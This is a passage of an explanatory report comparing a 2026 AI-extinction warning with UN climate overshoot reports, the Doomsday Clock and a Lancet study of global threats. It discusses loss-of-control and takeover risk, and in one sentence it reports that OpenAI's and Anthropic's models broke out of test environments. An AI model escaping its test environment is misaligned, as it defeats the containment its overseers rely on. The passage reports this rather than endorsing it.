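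On that last question, AI researchers usually mean a future in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. Benthall's complaint about the hazard is harder to answer from the posts alone, because Coxon named hacking and acquiring power as abilities AI would have but did not explain how they would lead to everyone's death.

Forlini complained that Coxon had failed to answer the essential question, "What are we supposed to do about it?" This is unfair to the sixth post, where Coxon mentions pacing agreements and a temporary ban, and to the seventh, where he asks researchers to speak up. But neither post gives an ordinary reader anything to do, and the first post, which most people saw, offers no remedy.

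Hamiel (2026) rejects the warning in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calling it "absolutely preposterous" and suggesting that Coxon had been "huffing the fumes" of his workplace. People who work together can talk each other into extreme beliefs. Marks observes that senior staff worry most, but that could be because they know more or because they have been there longer. The objection is weaker, though, because the worry isn't limited to Anthropic's staff. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10 percent when the question specified losing control of AI.

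Those numbers show that Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent was not unusual, but they are opinions, as his was. AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no past rate to check his estimate against. He also thought the risk from current models was low, but that qualification got much less attention than his figure.

Much of the exaggeration came from people retelling the warning. The Associated Press reported that Coxon's posts had reached "more than 100 million people overnight", but that figure counted views. paddo's summary says Hubinger put the risk of extinction at over 10 percent "this decade", but he had written "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The celebrity news site TMZ changed its emphasis within two days. The summary of its *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) says that people don't have to worry about AI wiping out the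 world "... yet". The summary of its later *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026) says readers will learn "just how much time we have left".

Davila Montenegro (2026) argues in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that Coxon's "could" describes a possible outcome, which repetition turns into a forecast with a date. For extinction to happen by that date, AI would have to acquire dangerous abilities in time, someone would have to deploy it, and it would have to defeat the safeguards and then kill everyone. Evidence that AI will acquire dangerous abilities isn't evidence that it will kill everyone. He adds that multiplying guessed probabilities for each step can mislead, because the steps may not be independent.

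He does not conclude that researchers should ignore the risk. He wants forecasters to state their assumptions and say what evidence would change their minds. Coxon does neither in his thread. He did give the Journal one prediction that people can start to check fairly soon, that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. But because he said only "could", an uneventful 2027 would not prove him wrong.

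## The UN report on passing 1.5°C and the AI warnings of the same month

On 2 September 2026, six days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) published *Limiting Overshoot*. *Limiting Overshoot* concluded that global warming will pass 1.5°C, probably within the next few years. Governments had promised to try to prevent that in the 2015 Paris Agreement. The publication is a threshold report, an official assessment that a measured quantity has passed, or will pass, an agreed limit. Several writers discussed the dangers of climate change and AI together that autumn, and some thought one was getting attention that the other deserved.

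### What 1.5°C refers to

The 1.5°C limit applies to a long-term average, so one year above it does not break the limit. Insurance Journal (2026) describes the limit as a "decades-long average temperature" compared with pre-industrial times, which scientists usually take to mean 1850 to 1900. ICLEI, a network of local governments, says in its article *Planning from above 1.5°C* that UNEP also means warming over several decades.

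Single years are a poor guide to long-term warming because of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that releases heat from the ocean and can raise the global average temperature for months. A 20-year average evens this out, but the one centred on the end of 2026 covers 2017 to 2036, so scientists cannot calculate it until 2037. Richard Betts, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter and one of the report's authors, proposed in 2023 that scientists combine ten years of measurements with ten years of forecasts instead.

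Warming is now about 1.4°C by the 20-year measure, according to the Associated Press story *World to surpass 1.5-degree climate goal ‘in the next few years’* (Borenstein, 2026). Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon* reports that two studies from February 2025 found the world had probably already entered the 20-year period that will average more than 1.5°C. These findings are compatible, because the early years of such a period can be cooler than its average.

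The 1.5°C figure is partly a political choice. After the Paris conference, the UN asked its climate scientists to study different limits. They found dramatic effects at 2°C that they did not find at 1.5°C, and the lower figure became generally accepted. Andrew Weaver, a climate scientist who did not work on the report, told Borenstein that 1.5°C is not "some magical climate cliff" and that every tenth of a degree avoided means less damage.

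### How UNEP made and launched the report

Betts's co-authors on the UN report included Joeri Rogelj of Imperial College London, Richard Dawson of Newcastle University (2026) and, according to IIASA's *UN report urges immediate action on overshoot*, several researchers at that institute in Austria. They assessed published research on warming, its effects and possible responses. Andy Reisinger, lead author of the chapter on cutting emissions, said in Science Media Centre's *Our ‘best remaining’ climate strategy* that he had received no funding for his part. Scimex's *Quick action needed as the world is set to get hotter* (2026), a notice for journalists, lists the report as peer-reviewed.

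UNEP had planned to publish the report in June, according to Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026). By September it had prepared the press thoroughly. Scimex offered journalists embargoed documents and a briefing. Science Media Centre collected comments from experts in New Zealand, and its counterparts in Australia, Britain, Spain, Taiwan and South Korea also collected expert comments.

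Both warnings had help from the press on the first day, since The Wall Street Journal had its article about Coxon ready before he posted. But much of the expert reaction to UNEP's report was available at once, while the reactions to Coxon came over five days and each gave newsrooms something new. If Hardy is right that a story needs fresh angles to last, UNEP's orderly launch could have shortened coverage of its report. This is a guess that could be tested with a database of dated articles.

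UNEP's announcement was also less new than some reports suggested. Reisinger called the September report the first from a UN agency to say "unambiguously" that the world would cross 1.5°C in the next few years, and Eos reported that UNEP had never before described staying below the limit as impossible. But UNEP had already said in November 2025 that warming would exceed 1.5°C, probably within a decade, as Dawn reported in *World will overshoot 1.5°C climate goal, UN says* (2025). In January 2026, Carlo Buontempo, who directs the European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service, told reporters, "We are bound to pass it." The September report shortened the timescale and examined in detail what to do afterwards.

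The headline of UNEP's press release, reprinted in the magazine LMD as *UNEP* (2026), gives both the bad news, that the world is "set to cross" 1.5°C, and a remedy, that it can still limit the excess, adapt and return. The Irish Times' *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026) has only the bad news in its headline and puts the remedy in the line below. Similarly, 2023 headlines about Hinton calling AI more urgent than climate change left out his remark that climate change was a huge risk too.

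Some readers who thought it was too late to stay below 1.5°C could have concluded that the goal no longer mattered. UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, tried to prevent this by insisting that 1.5°C "is still the goal", to be approached by bringing temperatures back down after they pass it.

### The main numbers

In UNEP's most optimistic scenario, warming peaks at 1.8°C around the middle of the century and then slowly falls, ideally to below 1.5°C by 2100. Scientists call temporarily exceeding the 1.5°C limit "overshoot". According to Argus Media, the scenario assumes that every country fully carries out its climate plans and that further net-zero targets are met. Governments' current policies would lead to 2.6°C of warming by 2100.

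To stop the warming, the world has to reach net zero, the point at which people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit. Reversing it requires removing more than they emit for decades. According to ICLEI, UNEP estimates that each 0.1°C of cooling would take about 220 billion tonnes of net removal.

Returning from 1.8°C to 1.5°C, three steps of 0.1°C, would therefore require removing about 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the world did this evenly over 50 years, it would have to remove about 13 billion tonnes a year beyond whatever it still emitted. That is more than a fifth of total greenhouse gas emissions in 2025, which were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. An industry or new forests would have to remove this much every year after people had already cut emissions almost to nothing.

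No large carbon removal industry exists. Eos reports only 12 successful projects that capture carbon from the air and store it underground. The UNEP report warns that just staying at net zero could fill the estimated storage space in sedimentary rock by 2200. Trees also store carbon, but they need land that farmers may want, and wildfires can release the carbon again.

Rogelj told Borenstein that every five years of delay in cutting emissions adds at least 0.1°C to the peak, which means at least another 220 billion tonnes to remove. ICLEI also stresses that some glaciers and species would not come back even if temperatures fell again.

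On 21 October, UNEP followed *Limiting Overshoot* with its annual report on the gap between what countries promise and what the temperature goals require. Keeping peak warming to 1.7 to 1.8°C, the lowest overshoot the report considers possible, would require emissions to fall 18 percent by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035. Countries' present pledges, even if fully carried out, would cut emissions by only 5 to 8 percent by 2030 and 11 to 15 percent by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Emissions in 2025 were about the same as in 2024.

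### The reports that followed in November

On 6 November, Copernicus said that 2026 was virtually certain to be the second calendar year above 1.5°C, after 2024. Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026) adds that Copernicus expected the average for 2023 to 2026 to exceed 1.5°C, although only two of those four years did so individually.

Three days later, as the UN climate conference opened in Antalya, Turkey, the World Meteorological Organization published its own update. *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026) predicts that 2026 will be one of the four warmest years on record. At the end of the month, Baddour's *Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels for First Consecutive Week* (2026) reported that a full week had averaged more than 2°C above pre-industrial levels.

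| Period | Warming above the pre-industrial level | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year average | About 1.4°C | Borenstein |
| 2023 to 2026 | Above 1.5°C (expected) | Xinhua |
| January to September 2026 | About 1.47°C | WMO |
| October 2026 | 1.75°C | Xinhua |
| One week in November 2026 | Above 2°C | Baddour |

These figures don't contradict one another. The shorter periods are hotter mainly because a very strong El Niño was building on top of long-term warming. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) expects it to reach record strength by December. WMO's figure of 1.47°C stops in September and so misses most of its effect. If October was at 1.75°C, November and December need to average only about 1.51°C for the whole year to exceed 1.5°C. (This is a rough sum, because it mixes figures from two organisations.)

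Only the September 2026 headlines, which said that the world was about to pass 1.5°C, were about the Paris limit. Anyone who saw just the headlines could easily think that the world had already passed 1.5°C in 2024 and had reached 2°C by November 2026.

### Which warning got more coverage?

The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder counts news stories worldwide about climate change or global warming each month. The university's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026) describes a decline in a year that included the Los Angeles fires and a European heatwave that killed more than 24,000 people. Newspaper coverage in the first eight months of 2026 was 25 percent lower than in the same months of 2025, according to MeCCO's *Windfall war profits* (2026). If the 14 percent decline also applies to newspaper coverage in those months, coverage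 fell by about a third in two years.

Climate coverage partly recovered during the hot summer of 2026. MeCCO's *Uncharted territory* (2026) records that newspaper coverage rose 19 percent from June to July and stories from international news agencies rose 33 percent. In August, newspaper coverage fell 1 percent while agency coverage rose another 6 percent.

Even a large rise in coverage in September would not show that UNEP's report had caused it, because a monthly total also includes other climate stories. Newspaper coverage rose 22 percent from August to September in 2025, according to MeCCO's *In front of drowning nations* (2025), although UNEP published no overshoot report that month. In 2026, the report came out in the same week as news of a disastrous flood in Nepal. The journalism organisation Covering Climate Now asked in *Is Nepal a Turning Point in Climate Coverage?* whether newsrooms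 were at last connecting such disasters with global warming.

Coxon's 169 million views don't allow a comparison either, because MeCCO counts articles, and the number of readers per article varies widely. To compare the two warnings fairly, researchers would have to count stories about each in the same newspapers over the same weeks. They would need search terms that exclude articles about chatbots in schools and flood stories that mention the climate only in passing. They would also have to decide whether a story about Hubinger's reply, or Hinton's reaction to it, counts as coverage of Coxon.

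How long each subject stayed in the news is just as hard to compare. Views of Coxon's first post had almost stopped growing after five days, but that is weak evidence of how long newspapers kept writing about AI risk. Climate scientists had official announcements to make in September, October and twice in November, which gave editors regular occasions for coverage that didn't depend on a resignation. But Nieman Reports' *What Is Happening to Climate Journalism?* (2026) describes a wave of layoffs among the reporters who would have covered these announcements, in a field that has long had only a small share of the news.

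### How writers joined the two subjects

The Spectator presented AI as the greater threat, the kind of ranking that Hinton had made cautiously in 2023. Such a ranking depends on the odds. If there is one chance in a thousand that AI kills all 8 billion people, the expected toll is 8 million. At one chance in a million, it is 8,000, fewer than the European heatwave killed in 2025. Nobody can say with confidence which of these odds is closer to the truth, and many AI researchers would put the odds far higher than either.

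Ranking dangers by the worst that could happen puts AI first for anyone who accepts that it could cause extinction, but ranking them by what is certain puts climate change first, because it is already killing people. A government deciding how to divide its money needs more than either ranking, because it must also consider how much good the money would do.

The journalist Chico Harlan, in the article that The Star reprinted in October, wrote that AI was taking the place of climate change in public conversation. That could happen even if AI were no worse than climate change, or not dangerous at all. The fall in climate coverage is consistent with his view, but it began well before September 2026, so Coxon's thread can't have started it. Layoffs could explain part of the fall, and so could wars, which compete for news coverage. Puel (2026) observes in *La planète brûle. Les médias regardent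 ailleurs* that in France, worry about the climate has been increasing while coverage falls. Coverage of climate change can evidently fall without people worrying less about it. Experiments can test whether one worry pushes out another.

In Tech Policy Press, Hattiangadi and her co-authors argued that talk of AI doom distracts people from warming, including the emissions of the data centres that AI runs on. The point about data centres is strong, because burning gas to power them adds to warming whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. Regulating only the risk of extinction would not address those emissions.

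But a distraction can also be a real danger, so the argument gives no reason to think that the AI warnings are false. The two causes also overlap. If governments slowed the race to superintelligence, as Coxon wanted, companies would probably build fewer data centres. A campaigner worried about emissions and one worried about extinction could therefore support the same limit on construction for different reasons. They would disagree about a rule requiring safety tests before release, which might do nothing for the climate.

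Some climate sceptics dismissed both warnings as the same false alarm, arguing that experts keep announcing catastrophes that justify more control over industry. For climate, this argument fits the measurements poorly, because scientists had been too optimistic about when warming would reach 1.5°C. Insurance Journal reports that the world could pass that level before 2030, a decade earlier than scientists predicted when governments signed the Paris Agreement.

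That weakens the general claim that expert alarms are always exaggerated, so the sceptics need a separate argument about AI. It doesn't show that the AI researchers are right, because they are different people using different methods.

### What scientists can measure, and what governments have agreed

Scientists can measure the planet's temperature, and separate organisations can check one another's figures. Researchers can test what AI systems are able to do, but they have no accepted way to turn the results into the odds that AI will kill everyone, so estimates like Hubinger's rest on judgement.

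This is the most important difference between the two warnings, although people often exaggerate it by comparing unlike claims. UNEP's most confident forecast is about temperature, and its report is much less definite about when an ice sheet might become unstable or how many people might die. The closest equivalent to the temperature forecast in Coxon's thread is his prediction that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything", which people will be able to check before long. His claim about extinction is more like a claim about the worst that 2.6°C of warming could do, which also requires judgement. Climate scientists still have much more evidence for that judgement, because they can study how the planet behaved in earlier warm periods, while no superintelligence has ever existed to study.

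Governments have also not agreed on a limit for AI comparable to 1.5°C, or even on what to measure. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of deaths and injuries to help decide which risks companies must manage and employees may report, but it does not set a level of capability at which a company must stop. Without a limit, no official body can announce that the world is about to pass it, so reporters depend more on accidents and resignations for a reason to write about the danger.

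An agreed limit causes its own difficulties. Borenstein notes that UN officials kept saying 1.5°C was within reach after experts had concluded that it wasn't. They then had to explain how the limit could remain the goal after the world had passed it. Jim Skea, who chairs the IPCC, admitted that "exceeding" and "limiting" can sound like opposites to a lay person. In Carbon Brief's *Overshoot*, he points out that the same course of emissions can take warming above 1.5°C for a time and still limit it to 1.5°C in the long run.

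Overshoot has no clear equivalent for the worst AI risks. A world at 1.8°C can return to 1.5°C with enormous effort, even if it can't recover everything it lost. People can't recover from extinction, and if they lost control of an AI system, they might never regain it. A limit on AI would therefore have to leave a wide margin for error. Such a limit would be harder to agree on, because companies would have to stop while their products still seemed safe.

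### Assessments and individual voices

UNEP's report should be compared with a collective assessment of AI, because comparing it with Coxon's thread makes climate science look careful and AI research look excitable. The best-known such assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026, under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with Hinton. More than 30 countries and international organisations backed it. Like the IPCC's reports, it reviews existing research and does not tell governments which policies to adopt.

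It is far more reserved than Coxon about extinction-level risks. The experts judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control for good, but were improving in relevant areas. They also reported that some researchers consider such a loss of control implausible, while others consider it likely. They gave no date or overall probability.

The disagreement is useful information that a resignation thread doesn't show. Several colleagues who agreed with Coxon said so in public, but people who disagree with a viral post have less reason to reply to it. An assessment has to include their views, but it takes a long time to produce. The 2026 edition came out months before OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of test environments, so by September its account of what AI systems could do was dated. Global temperature changes slowly enough for the IPCC to spend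 years on a report. Its special report on cities went to governments and experts for review in 2026 and is due for approval in March 2027, according to ICLEI.

The International AI Safety Report also has no agreed threshold to measure against. It can describe evidence that a danger is growing, but it can't give news as simple as the world passing a well-known limit. That may be one reason why one person's blunt statement, with a date, drew so much attention.

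Some climate scientists are blunt too. Bill Hare, who heads Climate Analytics and helped write earlier IPCC reports, said on the day of publication that UNEP had done a good job of describing "the hole we've dug ourselves into" and a poor job of showing the way out. Climate Analytics complained that the report mentions phasing out fossil fuels only once, in passing. Unlike the AI warnings, Hare's criticism responded to a long public document that anyone could read.

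### Is the remedy known?

"We know how to and can still do this," Reisinger wrote of cutting emissions to net zero by the middle of the century. On this view, which Hinton and Hopkins share, the world knows how to deal with climate change but lacks the will, and it does not know how to deal with AI.

UNEP's figures make that contrast less clear than it was in 2023. People know how to slow and stop the warming, because wind turbines and solar panels exist, but nobody has shown how to remove 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide afterwards, or where to put it. The longer governments wait to cut emissions, the more they depend on carbon removal, which engineers have not yet developed at anything like the necessary scale.

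As with climate change, the well-understood remedy for AI risk is restraint, and the alternative relies on a future invention. Stopping development is simple to describe, but nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that reliably does what people want.

The comparison with climate change fails when it comes to trust between countries. Wind turbines can replace coal plants, but nothing would replace the benefits of AI, so each country that held back would have more reason to suspect its rivals of cheating. Compliance is also harder to verify, because a company could improve an AI model in an ordinary-looking building without telling anyone, whereas scientists can account for the carbon dioxide released by burning coal.

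### An industry that denied the danger and one that proclaims it

Oil companies spent many years casting doubt on climate science. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes showed in 2023 that Exxon's scientists had been predicting global warming accurately since the late 1970s, while the company questioned the science in public. Alex Macmillan, a professor of environmental health, compared the companies most responsible for climate change to the tobacco industry and told Science Media Centre that they are still "successfully undermining life-saving action".

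At AI companies, by contrast, employees themselves warn of the danger, and Anthropic's chief executive agreed with most of what Coxon wrote. This makes the warnings more believable, since people have little reason to invent harm from a product they are paid to work on. But the warnings are weaker evidence than a similar admission from an oil company would be, because a reputation for building something powerful enough to end the world can attract investors and recruits, while an oil company is unlikely to raise its share price by accepting blame for a flood.

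Admitting a danger also commits a company to very little. An AI company can admit a risk of extinction and keep expanding, just as an oil company can keep expanding while denying warming. OpenAI opposed SB 53 even though its own staff had long discussed the risks of superintelligence, and Anthropic kept working towards superintelligence without a plan for making it safe.

The public is also in a weaker position with AI because outsiders can't examine a model that a company has not released, or read the internal documents that Sharma mentioned in his footnote. Exxon's denials eventually failed because scientists at universities and government agencies could measure the atmosphere themselves. If AI companies began to deny the danger they now admit, proving them wrong would be much harder.

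## AI on the same list as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

AI appears on longer lists of catastrophes as well as in comparisons with climate change alone. Three of these lists drew wide coverage: a statement about extinction in May 2023, the Doomsday Clock of January 2026, and a study of global threats that the medical journal The Lancet published in October 2026. AI's place on each list depends on what the authors mean by AI and what they are trying to measure.

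### One sentence in May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its statement four weeks after Geoffrey Hinton left Google. The 22-word statement says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large-scale risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

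CJR's *Q&A* (2023), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, gives two reasons for keeping the statement so short. The signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, also thought that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message. The drawback is that signing committed nobody to much. Sam Altman could sign beside people who wanted his company to pause its work, because the sentence does not blame anyone or propose a law.

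Neither reason explains why climate change is missing. Hendrycks was talking about remedies, and adding "climate change" would have taken only two more words. The most likely explanation is that the sentence is about extinction, and few scientists expect warming to kill everyone. But few expect a natural pandemic to do that either, and "such as" shows that pandemics and nuclear war were only examples. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock both signed despite the omission.

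Some critics thought the statement drew attention away from harm that AI companies were already doing, including to the climate. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from their own practices, including "profligate energy usage".

### The Doomsday Clock

Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. Since 1947 the Bulletin has used a clock face to show how close it thinks people are to destroying the world, with midnight representing catastrophe. Its Science and Security Board sets the time, usually once a year. John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, told CJR that the board includes leading experts on each threat it considers and discusses how the threats interact, for example when armed forces automate the command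 of their weapons.

On 27 January 2026, the board moved the Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The board criticised the great powers for becoming more aggressive and nationalistic. It cited conflicts involving nuclear-armed states and the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, as well as record warmth and weak national climate policies. It was also worried about "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Its concerns about AI included military uses and the spread of false information.

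These are mostly ways for AI to make other dangers worse. Mecklin described the Bulletin's interest in new technologies similarly in 2020, calling them a "threat multiplier" for nuclear weapons and climate change. The signatories of the 2023 statement, by contrast, worried that AI itself could cause extinction. That year, the board discussed experts' disagreements over whether superintelligence would ever exist.

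The board that sets the Clock doesn't use a formula. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the first one for a magazine cover and put it at seven minutes to midnight because she liked how it looked. Another board with the same evidence could choose three minutes instead of 85 seconds, and nobody could show that either board had made a mistake. If two teams disagreed this much about the planet's temperature, they could check their instruments for errors.

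The Clock's movement from one year to the next is a little more informative, because it shows whether a group of experts has become more worried. But the group's members change, and so do the dangers it considers. The board began to take climate change into account in 2007, and each danger it adds gives it another reason to move the hand forward. A single hand also cannot show that one danger has grown while another has shrunk. When the Clock moved to 90 seconds in January 2023, the main reason was the war in Ukraine, but someone who saw only the new time could have thought the reason was AI.

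### What the Lancet study measured

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health launched its study in Berlin on 11 October 2026, after about three years' work. AI was a late addition to the list of threats. IHME, the Seattle health research institute that led the work, listed pandemics, climate change, conflict and several other threats when it introduced the commission, but not AI (IHME, 2022).

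The researchers counted disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), the years of healthy life that people lose to illness, disability and early death. For each threat, they modelled the best and worst plausible futures between 2025 and 2100. The gap between the two is the loss they think policy could still prevent, not the total harm, so a threat that would do the same enormous harm whatever governments did would score close to zero.

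That helps explain why obesity has the highest figure, 23.1 billion DALYs, in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026). The Covid-19 pandemic accounted for about half a billion. Seventeen threats passed the commission's threshold of one billion. Dockrill adds that the threats' totals can't be added together, because the researchers calculated each one separately and the same person's lost years can count towards several threats.

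The commission arranged the 17 in a pyramid and put two at the top for their "extinction potential" before 2100. One is nuclear war followed by famine, which could happen if smoke blocked the sunlight that crops need. The other is the malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons. Climate change is among the 15 below, along with obesity, smoking and natural pandemics. The top tier covers only extinction before 2100, and Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, understands the study to treat climate change as a real extinction risk in later centuries.

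The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes, which could in theory kill everyone but are very unlikely to do so this century. It also left out mirror life, since nobody has made any and it is too early to put numbers on the danger. The Clock's board did not need numbers, so it had been able to include mirror life nine months earlier.

The commission had no past cases from which to estimate the risk from AI, so it took its odds from a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, according to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026). The participants included 80 subject experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. Superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.4 percent, and AI specialists put it at 3 percent. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

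The forecasts were four years old when the commission published them, and they predated ChatGPT's release. The superforecasters also underestimated how fast AI would progress. They gave only about a 2 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This is a good reason to ask them again, but it doesn't prove that their extinction figure is too low, because AI can become capable quickly without causing extinction.

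The odds and the pyramid also cover different risks. Tournament participants estimated the odds of extinction caused by AI in any way, including by systems that escape human control. The commission's category is people using AI to do harm. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger were mainly worried about AI that nobody could control, so AI's place at the top of the pyramid does not confirm their warning. The tournament figures are a better comparison, and Anderson points out that Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years is more than three times what the specialists gave for the rest of the century.

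### How "low" disappeared from the headlines

An editorial that The Lancet published with the study said that "the likelihood of both dangers remains low" but that either would bring an apocalypse. Common Dreams puts that sentence directly below the headline of *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 mentions the low likelihood in the first sentence of *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026).

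Other outlets were less careful. Euronews gave one article two headlines, neither of which mentions that the likelihood is low. The headline on its website names nuclear war and AI, but the one that appears when people share the article, Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026), leaves out nuclear war. Die Welt's *Человечество исчезнет к 2100-му году. Нас поджидают 17 фатальных угроз* (2026), a Russian translation of a German article, has a headline that means "Humanity will disappear by 2100. 17 fatal threats await us." One of the 17 threats is obesity. The translator may have written the headline.

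A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), claims in its headline that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity. The article bases this on the DALY totals, which it gives as 10.4 billion for AI misuse and 9.35 billion for nuclear war. It calls the difference huge, but the gap is about 11 percent and measures lost health, not likelihood. The forecasters in the tournament did think AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, which is close to the headline's claim, but the DALY totals don't support that claim.

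Some outlets left out extinction. Europa Press ran the headline *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026), which means "The 17 catastrophic threats that will decide human health before 2100". The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi summarised the same study as a warning about air pollution, climate change, obesity and drug-resistant infections.

The word "low" causes some of the confusion. An extinction risk of 3 percent by 2100 is about one chance in 33, and nobody would call that a low risk of a plane crashing on a flight. The commission could have reduced the confusion by repeating the two percentages wherever it used the word.

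### The same dangers in three different orders

AI can rank first or last on such a list, depending on the measure. The table compares four dangers by the chance that each ends or permanently ruins humanity's future, expected deaths up to 2100, and deaths so far.

| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe | Expected deaths by 2100 | Deaths so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 32 to 240 million | No mass deaths on record |
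| Pandemics | 1 in 30 (engineered) | About 50 million (natural) | More than 7 million from Covid-19, by official counts |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 133 million | Roughly 110,000 to 210,000, in 1945 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | No comparable figure | Millions a year linked to fossil fuels |

The second column gives the philosopher Toby Ord's personal estimates of the odds over the next hundred years, as reported by New Space Economy. He puts AI first by a wide margin. The Lancet commission also has AI at the top of its list, but largely for a different reason. Ord means AI that does not share human goals, while the commission means people misusing AI, especially to make biological weapons. Much of what the commission calls malicious AI would count as an engineered pandemic on Ord's list.

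The AI range for expected deaths is the tournament's odds of extinction multiplied by the 8 billion people alive today, which gives 32 million deaths at 0.4 percent and 240 million at 3 percent. The range leaves out deaths from disasters short of extinction.

The pandemic figure is based on another Lancet commission's estimate. Joi (2024), in *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study*, reports a 23 percent chance within ten years, and 48 percent within 25, of a pandemic that kills more than 25 million people. Both percentages fit a constant chance of about 2.6 percent a year. If that rate held for 75 years, the world could expect about two such pandemics and at least 50 million deaths.

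The 133 million for nuclear war is the 2026 commission's figure, according to 凤凰网. It can't be the toll of a war that kills everyone, which would be more than 8 billion, so the researchers probably reduced it to account for the chance that no such war happens. The article does not explain this. If they did not reduce it, the figure does not belong in this column.

AI ranks first of the three risks on the specialists' numbers and last on the superforecasters'. More careful arithmetic wouldn't settle the ranking, because it depends on which group the reader trusts.

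Climate change has the largest gap in the table. Lancet Countdown's *2025 Report* (2025) links millions of deaths each year to dependence on fossil fuels. Even two million a year until 2100 would total 150 million, more than the figure for nuclear war. But many of these deaths come from breathing dirty air, which would harm people even if the planet were not warming, and the 2026 commission counts air pollution as a separate threat. A fair figure for climate change would require separating deaths caused by warming from those caused by air pollution, and predicting how quickly countries will give up fossil fuels.

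AI has caused fewer deaths so far than nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. *The Lancet Commission on improving population health post-COVID-19* (Rutter, Wabnitz and Nambiar, 2026) puts the official count of Covid-19 deaths at more than 7 million. The true toll is much higher because many deaths were never officially recorded. For AI misuse, the closest equivalent is a list of attempts. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. One user was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Scientists sometimes do such work for legitimate reasons, so these cases may not all be misuse.

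Past deaths are the firmest evidence in the table, but they are a poor guide to disasters that have never happened. For example, a 1944 ranking by past deaths would have left out nuclear weapons.

### Is a common list a good idea?

*Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* argues for treating these dangers as one class of problem. They are unlikely but would do enormous harm, and public health agencies mostly leave them to others. Some defences also work against several of them. Testing sewage for unfamiliar viruses can detect an outbreak whether the virus came from a bat, a laboratory or a person who made it with a chatbot's help. Stored food would help after a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption.

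Institutions can share people as well as equipment. The American Institute of Physics describes a summer programme at the University of Chicago where students have worked on nuclear winter, pandemic monitoring and deception by AI agents. Daniel Holz, a physicist there who talks about the programme, also chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock. The Lancet commission wants a permanent monitor to keep its own list up to date, which would at least update the AI figures, now four years old.

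Lists also help readers compare risks. Someone who read only Coxon's thread in September would not have learned that nuclear war might carry similar stakes, or that obesity and poor schooling shorten lives on a scale that few catastrophes match.

The main argument against putting these risks on one list is that it makes very different evidence look alike. Obesity's 23.1 billion DALYs rest on death records and medical studies from around the world, and researchers can check the forecast against new data every year. The 10.4 billion for AI misuse describes something that has never happened. A chart would show both figures as the same kind of bar, one about twice as long as the other. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, warns of "deep uncertainty" and methodological problems throughout the field.

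Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, goes further. 凤凰网 quotes her as saying that estimates such as 10 or 20 percent are unscientific because they cannot be verified or falsified. This is a strong objection to presenting the numbers as measurements, but a weaker one to using them at all, because a government that refuses to estimate a danger still has to decide how much to spend on it, and even spending nothing implies an estimate.

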